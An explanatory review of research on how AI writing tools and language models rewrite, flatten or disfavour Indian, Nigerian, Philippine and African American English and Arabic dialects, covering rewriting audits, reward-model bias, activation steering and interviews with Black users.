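Some Indian English speakers do avoid Indian expressions in formal writing. In Gulf News' *The Indian-English phrases we should all be using*, someone who occasionally teaches journalism admits to using words like "prepone" "surreptitiously, in speech, if not in formal writing". A chatbot that removed "prepone" from this person's business letter would be doing what they wanted. But a columnist in the Deccan Herald admires "please do the needful" and "please revert with comments" as polite ways to end an email. A chatbot therefore can't be sure from the word "professional" which variety the writer wants, and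 knowing who will read the email would often help more.

Comparing the three prompts suggests that the word "professional" was not the main reason models removed Indian phrases. The neutral prompt, which asked only for better clarity and grammar, reduced the losses by just 19 percent. Models lost 53.1 percent of markers under the basic prompt, so a reduction of that size would still leave a loss of about 43 percent. The models had probably already learned to treat the dominant norm as better writing.

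Part of this comes from training data. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) compares 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and finds that the American ones predominate in all six collections of training text it examines and in 21 datasets used for later training. Models also wrote mainly American English when the prompt didn't specify a variety. Asking for British English reduced this tendency but did not always remove it. If models cannot reliably keep to British English, which has its own dictionaries and a vast literature, they are unlikely to do better with Nigerian English.

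Human feedback can add to the bias. Ugwuanyi (2026) argues in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* that companies usually tell the people who rate a model's answers to favour correctness and consistency, which in practice means standard English. Some of these raters live in Nigeria, Kenya or India, so they may be marking down forms they use themselves.

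Writers may come to share this preference. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that people have a reason to switch to standard English if a model serves them worse in their own variety. Writers who sincerely ask to sound professional can therefore be influenced partly by the bias, although an assistant can hardly refuse their request for that reason.

Readers outside a country can also misjudge what counts as professional there, so an American may mistake a Nigerian applicant's carefully formal English for a machine's. In 2024 the American investor Paul Graham posted that the word "delve" in an email was a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians replied that they had learned such words at school and used them in formal writing long before chatbots existed. Some commentators then blamed Nigerian workers for teaching ChatGPT the word. In a large collection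 of news writing, Ugwuanyi found "delve into" most often in Asian varieties of English, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, and less often in Nigerian English.

Naming the variety in the prompt does not reliably solve the problem. In *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (Ugwuanyi, Mair et al., 2026), the linguist Maria Kuteeva describes asking ChatGPT to put a paper's abstract into Nigerian English. The result included phrases such as "these big-big AI language tools" and was closer to Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language. Esther Airemionkhale, a Nigerian doctoral researcher, tried the same with a paragraph of her own in another chatbot and got Pidgin. No journal would accept such a text as formal Nigerian English. These are single trials, but Christian Mair, who has run similar experiments, reports the same problem with Jamaican English.

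### Grammar checkers without an audit

Norway's Språkrådet publishes the errors that writing programs miss and the correct words they wrongly flag as errors. No comparable public audit of a commercial grammar checker appears to exist for Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English.

The closest study is probably *A Corpus-Based Morphosyntactic Analysis of Grammarly-Corrected Philippine English Tweets* (2026), which examines how Grammarly corrected 160 tweets from eight cities in the southern Philippines. Grammarly often added or removed prepositions and inserted articles such as "the". The study concludes that many of these corrections were false positives, in which Grammarly marked a valid feature of Philippine English as an error.

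This is hard to judge from tweets, because people everywhere leave out small words when they type quickly. A missing "the" might be a feature of Philippine English, a shortcut or a mistake. Work emails or newspaper articles would give a clearer result, since their writers are more likely to choose their words carefully.

Companies offer settings for some national varieties of English. In *Get Ahead with Better Writing*, a page for customers in India, Grammarly promises "mistake-free" writing in several dialects, including Indian English. Grammarly says its dialect setting affects grammar and punctuation as well as spelling. Hemingway Editor's *How to set your preferred English dialect* lists Indian, Irish and South African English among its options, but not Nigerian or Singaporean English. Users can't tell from a setting's name whether the checker accepts "prepone" or "do the needful". Airemionkhale,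 who uses Grammarly for her academic writing, says she does not know how far its Indian option goes.

Without an audit, most of the evidence comes from individual users. Iker Erdocia, a linguist who works in Dublin, told Ugwuanyi and colleagues that AI writing assistants flag his use of "avail of", as in "to avail of a service", and suggest "avail themselves of" instead. He finds this strange because "avail of" is normal in Ireland. It is also common in India. Human reviewers of his papers also object to the phrase, so asking a colleague might not have shown him that the software was wrong.

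## Whether rewriting flattens everyone's prose

When a chatbot changes "kindly do the needful" to "please complete the task", it may be removing Indian English in particular, or it may be standardizing the phrase as it would anyone's writing. If models erase smaller varieties in particular, developers need to teach them those varieties. But if models make all writing more uniform, lighter editing would help everyone, especially writers who start furthest from the norm.

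### Halfway to the same average

Suppose ten employees write emails to the same manager. Nine are American and use 2 softening expressions, such as "kindly", per 100 words. The tenth is Indian and uses 12, so the group average is 3. A chatbot then moves each writer's rate halfway to that average.

| Writer | Before | After | Distance moved | Share of the distance to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
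| Each American | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The Indian | 12 | 7.5 | 4.5 | 50% |

The chatbot applies the same rule to everyone, but it changes the Indian writer's style nine times as much as an American's. The average is close to American habits only because most of the writers are American. A chatbot biased against Indian English in particular would move the Indian writer more than halfway to the average, perhaps to 4, and still move the Americans to 2.5.

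Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, analyse this kind of process mathematically. If writers have no lasting attachment to their own style, the differences between them shrink toward zero. Moving halfway each time would cut the gap of 10 expressions to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. But a writer may keep returning to a preferred style *r*, while giving some weight λ to the chatbot's style *q*. That writer settles at

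(1 − λ) × r + λ × q

With λ = 0.5 and *q* = 3, the Indian writer ends up at 7.5 and stays there.

The chatbot may also learn from its users' texts. If all the writers conform equally, its style ends up at the average of their preferred styles, weighted by how much each writer contributes to the training data. Even a chatbot that began with an Indian style would drift toward the Americans' style in this example. Personalized chatbots can preserve differences between writers. Thejaswi and colleagues tested their model only in simulations, so it describes what could happen to real writers, not what has happened.

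### Personal stories rewritten by three models

For *Voice Under Revision*, Tom van Nuenen of the University of California, Berkeley, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories averaging 244 words. The stories included Reddit posts, transcribed oral histories and written recollections. In one prompt he asked the model to "improve" the story, in another only to "rewrite" it, and in a third to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone.

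Under the "improve" prompt, each of the 13 measured style features moved in the same direction across all three models. Contractions fell by 31 percent. In one story about a breakup, for example, "I can't stop crying" became "I cannot stop crying". First-person pronouns fell by 9 percent, while commas rose by 67 percent. A measure of vocabulary variety rose by 53 percent as the models replaced repeated words with different ones.

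The rewrites also changed the narrators' stance toward their own experience. They had fewer causal words such as "because" and more abstract nouns such as "realization". They also had fewer clauses about doing or seeing something and more hindsight phrases such as "looking back". A person in the middle of a bad week may therefore come across as having already made sense of it.

The "rewrite" prompt moved every feature in the same direction as the "improve" prompt, and the average change was slightly larger (1.16 standard deviations compared with 1.11), so the word "improve" does not explain the shift. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change to 0.76.

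Rewriting can shift every text in the same direction and still leave them as different from each other as before, as it would if each text gained five commas. Van Nuenen therefore also compared how widely the texts varied on 58 features. Claude's rewrites varied less than the originals on 78 percent of them, Gemini's on 74 percent and GPT-5.4's on 60 percent. When Claude had instructions to preserve the author's voice, its figure rose to 95 percent, perhaps because it gave many narrators the same literary manner.

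Informal texts generally changed more. Features related to the author's voice changed by an average of 0.52 standard deviations in Reddit posts and 0.28 in the more formal recollections, as one would expect if the models pull everyone toward the same polished style. Van Nuenen also argues that contractions moved toward a common level, falling in the oral histories and rising slightly in the recollections. His figures support this less well, because he reports a small overall decrease for the recollections, and GPT-5.4 added contractions to the Reddit posts, which had the most to begin with.

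The study provides good evidence that rewriting flattens prose in general. It did not compare writers by dialect or first language, so rewriting might still flatten a Nigerian writer's prose more than an equally informal American's.

### Guessing a writer's first language

In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) compared eight groups of researchers, including Americans and Britons. They trained two language models on 1,600 research abstracts to guess the author's first language or, for native English speakers, the national variety. They then tested the models on 1,200 abstracts in computational linguistics, 50 from each group in each of three periods.

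The table shows the better classifier's results. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a group's abstracts that the classifier labels correctly with the share of its labels for that group that are correct.

| Author's background | Up to 2015 | 2016–2022 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| British English | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| French | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
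| German | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Italian | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Japanese | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Korean | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.62 |

Most of the decline in accuracy came before ChatGPT. Utami and Sasano connect it with the much better machine translation that became available around 2016. Accuracy fell further after 2022, so chatbots may have continued the trend, but this later drop was not statistically significant for either classifier.

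Distance from English alone does not explain the losses. Japanese authors became much harder to identify, while Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify as before. Utami and Sasano speculate that Chinese researchers use Chinese models, which may normalize English differently. British English also lost more than French or German, which is hard to explain if the tools only correct learners' mistakes.

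To test rewriting directly, Utami and Sasano had GPT-4o and two open models rewrite abstracts from all three periods, with prompts ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency. When GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the average score fell from 0.73 to 0.46. The share of British abstracts that the classifier recognized fell from 56 to 11 percent, while the share of American ones rose from 70 to 77 percent. The researchers see this as a shift toward American English.

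The classifier's totals for each answer, which can be worked out from their published figures, complicate that reading. Among the 400 oldest abstracts, rewriting raised the number classified as American from about 58 to 114, but it also raised the number classified as Korean from about 47 to 86. Among the 400 newest, the classifier called about 168 of the rewritten abstracts Korean and only 97 American. This may be because the Korean abstracts in the classifier's training data happened to resemble polished modern prose, as GPT-4o is unlikely to have made the rewrites sound Korean.

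Uluslu and colleagues saw something similar with learners' essays. When rewriting had removed most of the clues, GPT-4o often guessed Spanish, while Qwen3.6-Plus often guessed Chinese. A wrong guess therefore shows that the old clues have weakened, but it doesn't reliably show which variety the text now resembles.

Counting grammatical features avoids this problem. In the newest abstracts, European authors used articles such as "the" much less than before, approaching the level once typical of East Asian authors. Utami and Sasano think these authors are moving toward a style that language models tend to produce, which may not match how native speakers write.

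The comparison between periods has other weaknesses. The researchers inferred authors' backgrounds from names and affiliations, reused some abstracts where a group had fewer than 50, and did not know who had used a chatbot. Changes in research topics could also have made the later abstracts harder to classify.

### Older models and the author's age, sex and party

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi et al., 2025) tested a wider range of prompts on GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro, which newer models have long since replaced. The 12 prompts included requests to rephrase a text, correct its grammar, make it more concise and put it in plain language. The models rewrote 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all written before ChatGPT was released.

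The researchers combined five measures of complexity, such as how many words occur only once, and compared how much the texts varied before and after rewriting. Rewriting usually reduced this variation, but the effect depended on the model and the request. When asked to rephrase the Reddit stories, Llama 3 cut the variance by about half and GPT-3.5 by 31 percent. Gemini's 16 percent reduction was not statistically significant. When Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of the abstracts, their variance rose by 23 percent.

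Sourati and colleagues also tracked about 778,000 published stories, local news articles and abstracts over several years. The variance in complexity declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling among the abstracts, which fits the earlier decline that Utami and Sasano found.

The researchers also trained classifiers to predict characteristics of authors from their original texts, then applied the classifiers to the rewrites. For speeches by 710 members of the US Congress, the score for predicting the speaker's party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. The predictions also shifted toward older, male and Democratic speakers.

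The apparent pull toward one kind of person may come from the classifiers, which were trained only on unedited speeches. If older members use longer words, for example, any rewrite with longer words will seem to come from an older member. The study supports general flattening, but it did not compare dialects, nationalities or first languages, so it doesn't show whether smaller varieties fare worse than general flattening would predict.

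### How to tell the two explanations apart

Researchers would need to apply the same measure to majority and minority writers and report separately how far each group moved and in which direction. The share of the distance to the model's usual style that each writer moved is more informative than the raw distance, because the Indian writer in the invented example moved nine times as far under the same rule.

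A stricter test would pair an email in Indian English with an informal American one that is equally far from the model's usual style. If the model moved both toward that style by the same amount, general flattening would be enough to explain the result. If it consistently moved the Indian English email further, it would be correcting the variety itself.

Researchers could find the direction of the change by comparing the rewrites with unassisted writing by both groups. Indian rewrites might move toward ordinary American emails while American rewrites changed little, or both might move toward a style that neither group used before. The Cornell experiment included a similar comparison for inline suggestions, but the results were uncertain. The study of Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian markers did not allow one, because its list contained no American expressions for the models to remove.

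Human editors change texts too, so they are a useful baseline. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and LLM revisions of essays and finds that people made smaller changes, in more varied directions. The models shifted the essays' meaning in a common direction, and the shift remained worrying even when they were asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

*Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing* (Cong and Zhu, 2025) examined 627,384 papers from 2021 to 2023. When abstracts showed signs of GPT use, the writing of both native and non-native English speakers moved toward the style of GPT-3.5's revisions, while other authors' writing did not. But non-native speakers used GPT more, just as the Indian participants in the Cornell experiment relied more on suggestions, so even a tool that edits everyone's prose in the same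 way could change their writing more.

In *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues (2025) compared American papers with 5.65 million papers that had at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They identified the papers in this second group that had probably been written with AI from words such as "delve". Between 2022 and 2024, those papers' similarity to American ones rose by about 0.4 percent relative to the rest of the group. The result was much the same when the only American papers used were from 2021, so changes in American writing cannot explain it.

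Filimonovic and colleagues found a larger effect for countries whose languages are distant from English. That could be a bias against those authors, but the same pattern would appear if AI tools moved everyone the same share of the way toward the dominant style, because authors who started farther away would move more. The study left out papers written entirely in English-speaking countries, so it could not compare the share that each group moved.

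The evidence that AI rewriting flattens everyone's prose is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it has a separate tendency to erase smaller varieties. Flattening still affects some varieties more than others, because the common style is probably closer to American English than to Indian English.

### Can losing the traces protect a writer?

Some writers may be glad to lose these traces, since readers can't hold a first language against them if they can't detect it. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that fainter traces may reduce surveillance and discrimination. Filimonovic and colleagues found the strongest convergence among authors who probably had the least help with English, such as teams without a colleague in an English-speaking country. They see this as a sign that language barriers are falling, but leave open whether it means inclusion or greater dependence on one standard.

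Rewriting does not completely hide a writer's first language from a machine. Uluslu and colleagues found that GPT-4o still identified 46 percent of the Hindi speakers after a full rewrite of the learners' essays, well above its average for all writers. In an ordinary email, the sender's name may reveal the same information anyway.

These studies did not measure readers' decisions, so they can't show whether readers would have treated the writers worse if they had seen the original text. *Style over Substance?* (2026) comes closer, but its reviewers were language models, which showed no statistically significant preference between native-sounding and non-native-sounding versions of research papers. Rewriting papers in a more confident tone did raise the scores from two of the models, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3. Human reviewers and hiring managers may be more prejudiced. An experiment could send managers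 original and rewritten versions of the same job applications and compare how often each version leads to an interview.

Rewriting that protects one writer can also harm others. Thejaswi and colleagues show that people may conform more than is good for the group, because each gains from sounding clear and fluent but ignores what others lose when variety declines. An employee in Pune who removes "do the needful" may avoid one manager's prejudice, but if most colleagues do the same, the phrase will stand out more in the emails of those who keep it.

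## African American English in language models

Studies of rewriting compare a text before and after a model has edited it. A preference for one variety can also appear earlier, in the probabilities a language model gives to each possible next word as it writes. If words in Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in American schools, get higher probabilities even after a sentence in African American English (AAE), the text the model adds will tend to be in SAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports a test of this on six models, using posts by AAE speakers.

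### Finishing a sentence

The researchers started with an existing collection of tweets, whose creators had used locations and network analysis to infer which accounts belonged to African Americans. They kept tweets of at least ten words and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate each one into SAE, then translate the SAE version back into AAE. This produced 17,479 sets of three texts. Three native speakers of AAE checked 2,000 of the sets. In 91.3 percent of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the SAE version kept the meaning. That figure measures how often the speakers agreed, so it may differ from the share of accurate translations.

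The researchers then split each tweet and its SAE version into an opening and a continuation. One tweet opens with "But I ain't doing no dishes" and continues with "Imma stay in my room", for which the SAE alternative is "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six models picked the SAE alternative as the better continuation of the AAE opening, and all six picked it after the SAE opening.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers calculated perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. All six models gave SAE continuations lower perplexity than AAE continuations, even after AAE openings. A model that followed the writer's dialect would have favored AAE continuations there.

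The models also answered a multiple-choice question about which of the two continuations was best.

| Model | Chose SAE after an SAE opening | Chose SAE after an AAE opening |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Phi-4 | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 | 66.3% | 36.6% |

Most of the models responded to the opening. Phi-4 chose the SAE continuation about 19 percentage points less often after an AAE opening, though still more than half the time. Gemma 3 chose the AAE continuation 63.4 percent of the time after an AAE opening. DeepSeek-R1 chose the two continuations about equally often after either opening, as would be expected from random guessing.

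These percentages depend heavily on where the researchers cut the sentences. The continuation in the other dialect comes from a different version of the sentence, so words can be missing or repeated where it joins the opening. When the researchers chose the cut differently, Phi-4 picked the AAE continuation after AAE openings 60.1 percent of the time instead of 40.1 percent, which reverses its majority choice. They think clumsy joins made the models less likely to pick the SAE continuations in that version of the test, so they treat the multiple-choice results as secondary to a score based on probabilities.

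### The log-probability score

The score combines two comparisons, one for each opening:

b(SAE) = log P(SAE continuation | SAE opening) − log P(AAE continuation | SAE opening)

b(AAE) = log P(AAE continuation | AAE opening) − log P(SAE continuation | AAE opening)

b(SAE) and b(AAE) are each positive when the model gives the matching continuation the higher probability. The score, LP, is the average of b(SAE) − b(AAE) over all the tweets. It is zero if the model matches both dialects equally well and rises as the model favors SAE more.

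As an invented example, suppose that after the SAE opening the log probability is −20 for the SAE continuation and −50 for the AAE one, where a value closer to zero means a more probable text. After the AAE opening, the values are −25 for the SAE continuation and −40 for the AAE one. Then b(SAE) is 30, b(AAE) is −15, and the tweet adds 45 to the total before averaging.

The six models' averages ranged from 35 for Llama 3.1 to 89 for Gemma 3. By this measure, Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for SAE, although it was the only model that clearly chose AAE in the multiple-choice test. The probability a model gives to a sentence is evidently a poor predictor of which sentence it will pick when asked.

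The researchers also sorted the tweets by the AAE features they contained. In every model, tweets with features of sentence structure scored highest, especially those with negative concord, which uses more than one negative word for a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". Words placed before the verb, such as "done" in "she done finished", also had a fairly strong effect, and habitual "be" had a smaller one. This comparison is between different tweets, so those with "ain't nobody" may also have been longer or had more unusual spellings. Changing only the negation in each tweet would be a better test.

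### Rare spellings

Unusual spellings can raise perplexity in any dialect. One of the study's examples of a model favouring SAE is a tweet that opens "My Fone Kno Me So Well" and ends with "Hang Upp". The capital letters and the second "p" are not part of AAE grammar, and a model would assign them a low probability whoever wrote them.

The log-probability score counts this effect twice. If odd spellings lower the log probability of an AAE continuation by 10 after either opening, b(SAE) rises by 10 and b(AAE) falls by 10, so the score rises by 20. Adding b(SAE) and b(AAE) would cancel the penalty and measure how far the model adjusts to the writer. In the invented example, the sum is 15, because the AAE opening reduced the SAE continuation's lead from 30 to 15.

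*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) offers some evidence on how much spelling matters. Nine models had a higher prediction loss on reasoning problems in AAE than on the same problems in SAE, by an average of 0.56 on the natural-log scale, or about 75 percent higher perplexity. Yang also calculated how training on each text would change a model's internal settings. By that measure, AAE differed from SAE about as much as SAE with 15 percent of its characters missing did.

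Unusual spelling is unlikely to be the only reason AAE reduced the models' accuracy. AAE lowered accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for randomly misspelled or translated versions of the problems. Feeding the models text one character at a time, instead of in ready-made word pieces, did not consistently narrow the accuracy gap.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested models on continuations and sentiment labels, not on editing tweets, so its title goes further than its evidence. The results don't show how often a chatbot asked to fix typos would also change "ain't doing no dishes". They are more relevant to inline suggestions, where a preference for SAE continuations, whatever its cause, could affect what the user sees.

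### Sentiment labels

In the other part of the study, the models labelled each text as positive, negative or neutral. The label should not depend on the dialect, but it may change if the translation altered the meaning. The researchers therefore introduced conditional Dialect Group Invariance (cDGI), which counts only tweets that receive the same label in the original AAE and in the back-translated AAE:

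cDGI = P(AAE label = SAE label | AAE label = back-translated AAE label)

If 90 of 100 tweets get the same label in both AAE versions, and the SAE version also gets that label for 72 of those 90, then cDGI is 72/90, or 0.8. The researchers also excluded tweets whose back-translation the native speakers had not judged natural.

Gemma 3 scored highest at 0.866, followed by Phi-4 (0.827), Mistral (0.815), Phi-3 (0.792), DeepSeek-R1 (0.583) and Llama 3.1 (0.525). The sentiment label therefore changed with the dialect for 13 to 48 percent of these tweets, depending on the model.

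The upper end of that range is weak evidence of dialect bias. The published figures imply that Llama 3.1 gave the two AAE versions the same label only about half the time, hardly more often than it did for the AAE and SAE versions (47 percent). A model that picked one of the three labels at random would have a cDGI of about 0.33 even with no dialect bias. Phi-3 provides clearer evidence, because it gave the two AAE versions the same label about 97 percent of the time, but the AAE and SAE versions only 78 percent of the time.

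### Steering a model toward AAE

The researchers then used activation steering to try to weaken the preference for SAE without retraining the models. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and steering changes these numbers while the model is running.

The researchers first found a direction that separates the two dialects. They ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE openings through each model and recorded the activations at the last token. They then subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE activations, averaged the differences and scaled the average to a length of 1. An average difference of (3, 4), for example, has a length of 5, so the direction would be (0.6, 0.8).

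To choose where to apply it, they added random noise to the numbers representing AAE features in 1,200 sentences, then restored the original activations one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where restoring the activations moved the model most toward the AAE continuation.

Finally, they added the direction at those four layers for every token:

new activations = old activations + β × w × direction

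Here β sets the overall strength, and w gives more weight to the layers that mattered most in the previous step. If β × w were 0.5, the example would add (0.3, 0.4). The researchers chose β for each model using 1,000 other pairs, then tested the steered models on 2,000 pairs they had not used before. For comparison, they fine-tuned each model on continuations that matched the dialect of the opening.

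| Model | Chose AAE after an AAE opening | With fine-tuning | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 32.6% | 42.7% | 56.9% |
| Phi-4 | 39.3% | 45.1% | 58.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 41.3% | 53.7% | 65.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.8% | 50.9% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 42.9% | 51.8% | 61.0% |

Steering raised the share of AAE choices by 18 to 24 points. It barely affected how often the models chose SAE after SAE openings, and scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by at most 2.5 points. But the steered models still chose SAE after 34 to 50 percent of AAE openings, and the log-probability score fell by only 7 to 21 percent. The strongest steering also reduced Phi-4's share of SAE choices after SAE openings from 89 to 68 percent on the pairs used to choose β.

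The gains from steering are more reliable than the starting levels. Before steering, Gemma 3 chose AAE in 42.9 percent of these cases, compared with 63.4 percent in the main audit. The researchers warn that the two parts used different sets of tweets, but a 20.5-point gap is large for samples from the same collection.

Steering also did better than prompting, but one of the two prompts was a weak comparison. It told the models to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent and judge only the meaning, which doesn't encourage them to match the writer's dialect. The other prompt, which showed four examples of matching continuations, raised AAE choices by 5 to 10 points.

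Three native speakers also compared text that the models had written. For each of 200 AAE openings, they saw a steered and an unsteered continuation without knowing which was which. This blinding was especially important because the raters belonged to the research team. They judged the steered continuation a better match for the writer's dialect in 73.0 percent of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8 percent, with the rest tied. They also found the steered text more natural in 63.3 percent of cases and the unsteered text in 10.6 percent.

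They flagged exaggerated or stereotyped AAE in 35.2 percent of the unsteered continuations and 5.1 percent of the steered ones. The unsteered models apparently attempted the dialect in many cases and did it badly. The higher rate would be surprising if the models simply defaulted to SAE, because a text in SAE contains no AAE to exaggerate.

### Arabic dialects

*Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?* (Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues, 2026) applied similar steering to Arabic. Modern Standard Arabic dominates the text Arabic models train on, so they often answer in it even when someone writes in a regional dialect. The study used two Arabic models, ALLaM and Fanar, and covered four dialect groups: Egyptian, Moroccan, Gulf and Levantine.

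One of the two methods compared adds a direction calculated from matching sentences in a dialect and in Modern Standard Arabic. The other strengthens individual neurons, the small units within a layer, that are active mainly for one or a few dialects. Eight Arabic speakers rated 7,200 answers for fluency, coherence and authenticity. For Egyptian questions, ALLaM's average rating rose from 3.70 out of 5 to 4.11 with the neuron method and 4.23 with the added direction.

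When the question was in Modern Standard Arabic, the neuron method failed completely, while adding the direction still produced some dialect. The selected neurons made up less than 1 percent of the units in the relevant parts of the model and captured only 5 to 21 percent of the dialect direction. Most of what distinguishes a dialect therefore seems to be spread across many units.

Steering did not always improve the answers. Fanar's Moroccan answers became more authentic but less fluent and coherent, and their average human rating fell from 3.01 to 2.66. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers also used as a judge, rated the steered answers much higher than the unsteered ones, so a developer who relied only on its ratings would have wrongly concluded that steering had improved the answers.

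Explicitly asking for Egyptian dialect in the prompt also worked well. ALLaM scored 0.63 on an automatic measure of the dialect with this instruction and 0.51 with the added direction. When the user's preferred dialect is already known, changing the model's activations may be unnecessary.

### How preference tuning can teach the bias

In preference tuning, people or models choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers to prompts. They then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher scores. A common alternative, direct preference optimization, adjusts the language model from the pairs without a separate reward model.

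Raters who favour standard English can pass that preference on to the model. Their comparisons may also include too little African American English for the reward model to learn to score it accurately.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The prompts and answers were translated into African American English (AAE) using a set of rules. All 17 models were worse at identifying the preferred answer in AAE, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For example, when the prompt was in Standard American English, "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN. When the prompt was in AAE, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored "1234" above the refusal.

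The reward models also scored AAE answers lower than SAE answers with the same meaning, even when the prompt was in AAE. A language model trained with these scores would therefore learn to answer AAE speakers in SAE.

However, rule-based translations can sound unnatural, and reward models may score them lower for that reason. Mire and colleagues therefore also used 2,365 pairs of AAE and SAE texts written by people. Six reward models significantly favoured SAE on these pairs, nine favoured AAE and two showed no significant preference. The human texts came mostly from Twitter and had no prompts, so they were unlike the material reward models normally score. The study gives good evidence that reward models handle AAE less reliably, but it doesn't establish whether they generally penalize AAE as people write it.

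Yang also found no uniform penalty when ten reward models scored the same correct answers to questions in AAE and SAE. On average, the models gave slightly higher scores to the SAE version for questions about algorithms and to the AAE version for questions about logic and planning.

### Before and after preference tuning

Much of the problem begins with the text models are first trained on. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier work finding that AAE accounts for only 0.007 to 0.18 percent of the documents in major training collections. Filters meant to remove toxic or low-quality text discard AAE disproportionately, and language identification software makes more mistakes on it.

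Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, followed ten series of open models through each stage of training. They sent the models the same requests in different varieties and measured how closely the replies matched the user's variety. On their scale, 0 means the replies don't change with the user's variety, and 1 means they differ as much as the requests do. Before any tuning, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 for British spelling but only 0.022 for African American English (AAE). After preference tuning, its score was down to 0.058 for British spelling and close to zero for AAE.

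The replies contained so little AAE before preference tuning that tuning can't have removed much. But replies don't show everything a model has learned, so Kou and colleagues also compared how tuning changed the probabilities of two replies with the same content, only one of which matched the user's variety. After they adjusted for each reply's initial probability, tuning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singaporean English in all ten series.

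This could reflect the higher prestige of British and Australian English, or a difference between spelling and grammar, since the AAE replies differed from SAE mainly in grammar. Fewer than 1 percent of the prompts in the two preference datasets they checked contained recognizable dialect, so the models had few direct examples to learn either pattern from.

Adding such examples is hard to get right. When Kou and colleagues trained a small model on pairs that always ranked the dialect reply higher, it matched users' dialect more only once these pairs made up a third of the data. It then also used dialect in replies to people who had written in SAE. A second version rewarded replies with about as much dialect as the user's message and penalized those with too much. This largely stopped the unwanted dialect, but AAE features were still only 17 percent as dense in replies to AAE users as in the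 users' own messages. The model also kept using some dialect when people explicitly asked for Standard English.

Chatbots don't have to answer everyone in SAE, though. Five commercial chatbots that Kou and colleagues tested hardly matched AAE, with scores of at most 0.009, but scored between 0.116 and 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin.

### What Black users disliked about correction

In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) asked 13 Black Americans about their experience with writing tools and watched them use two. The participants spent three minutes in Google Docs writing a piece of gossip as if texting their best friend, and then discussed how the program had marked their text. The interviewer then pasted the text into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the story in the same tone and vernacular.

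Several participants said autocorrect changed AAE words or slang in their messages to friends, and they had to go back and restore them. One expected a phone to flag "fleek", meaning perfect, and suggest "flake". She concluded that such software "wasn't built for us". Another had tried to train her phone to accept her words, but it kept changing them.

The red underline also hurt people who knew their spelling was right. One woman hated seeing it under her own name and other Black people's names, and said it made her self-conscious about using the marked words. Another participant objected that "just because it doesn't understand it doesn't mean it's wrong". Some worried that children would think the software's version was the only correct way to write.

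Many of the same people found these tools useful at work for making their emails sound more professional, and one thought the tools could help applicants get past automated screening. One woman said she used Grammarly to sound more intelligent, and added that it made you sound "like a Caucasian person".

The study can't show how common these views are. Some participants came from the lead researcher's network, all but one were under 35, and ten had at least a bachelor's degree. Most of their complaints about correction concern autocorrect and spelling checkers, so they are not direct evidence about the language models in the 2026 audit. The complaints do show that marking a writer's words as errors can do harm even when the writer rejects the marking.

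### What they disliked about imitation

Some participants had looked forward to seeing ChatGPT answer in their own style, but the results mostly disappointed them. When one participant wrote about a rapper's family being "a lil sus", ChatGPT's continuation added slang she had not used, with lines about giving her friend "the 411" and staying "woke". Another gave ChatGPT's attempt an "A for effort" but said it was not how she would naturally talk.

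A third was much more critical. She compared ChatGPT's language to "old 70's movies" with Black characters and called its continuation of her story almost disrespectful. She objected partly because ChatGPT used slang incorrectly, but she also disliked having a machine repeat her community's language back to her and felt that it was making assumptions about her.

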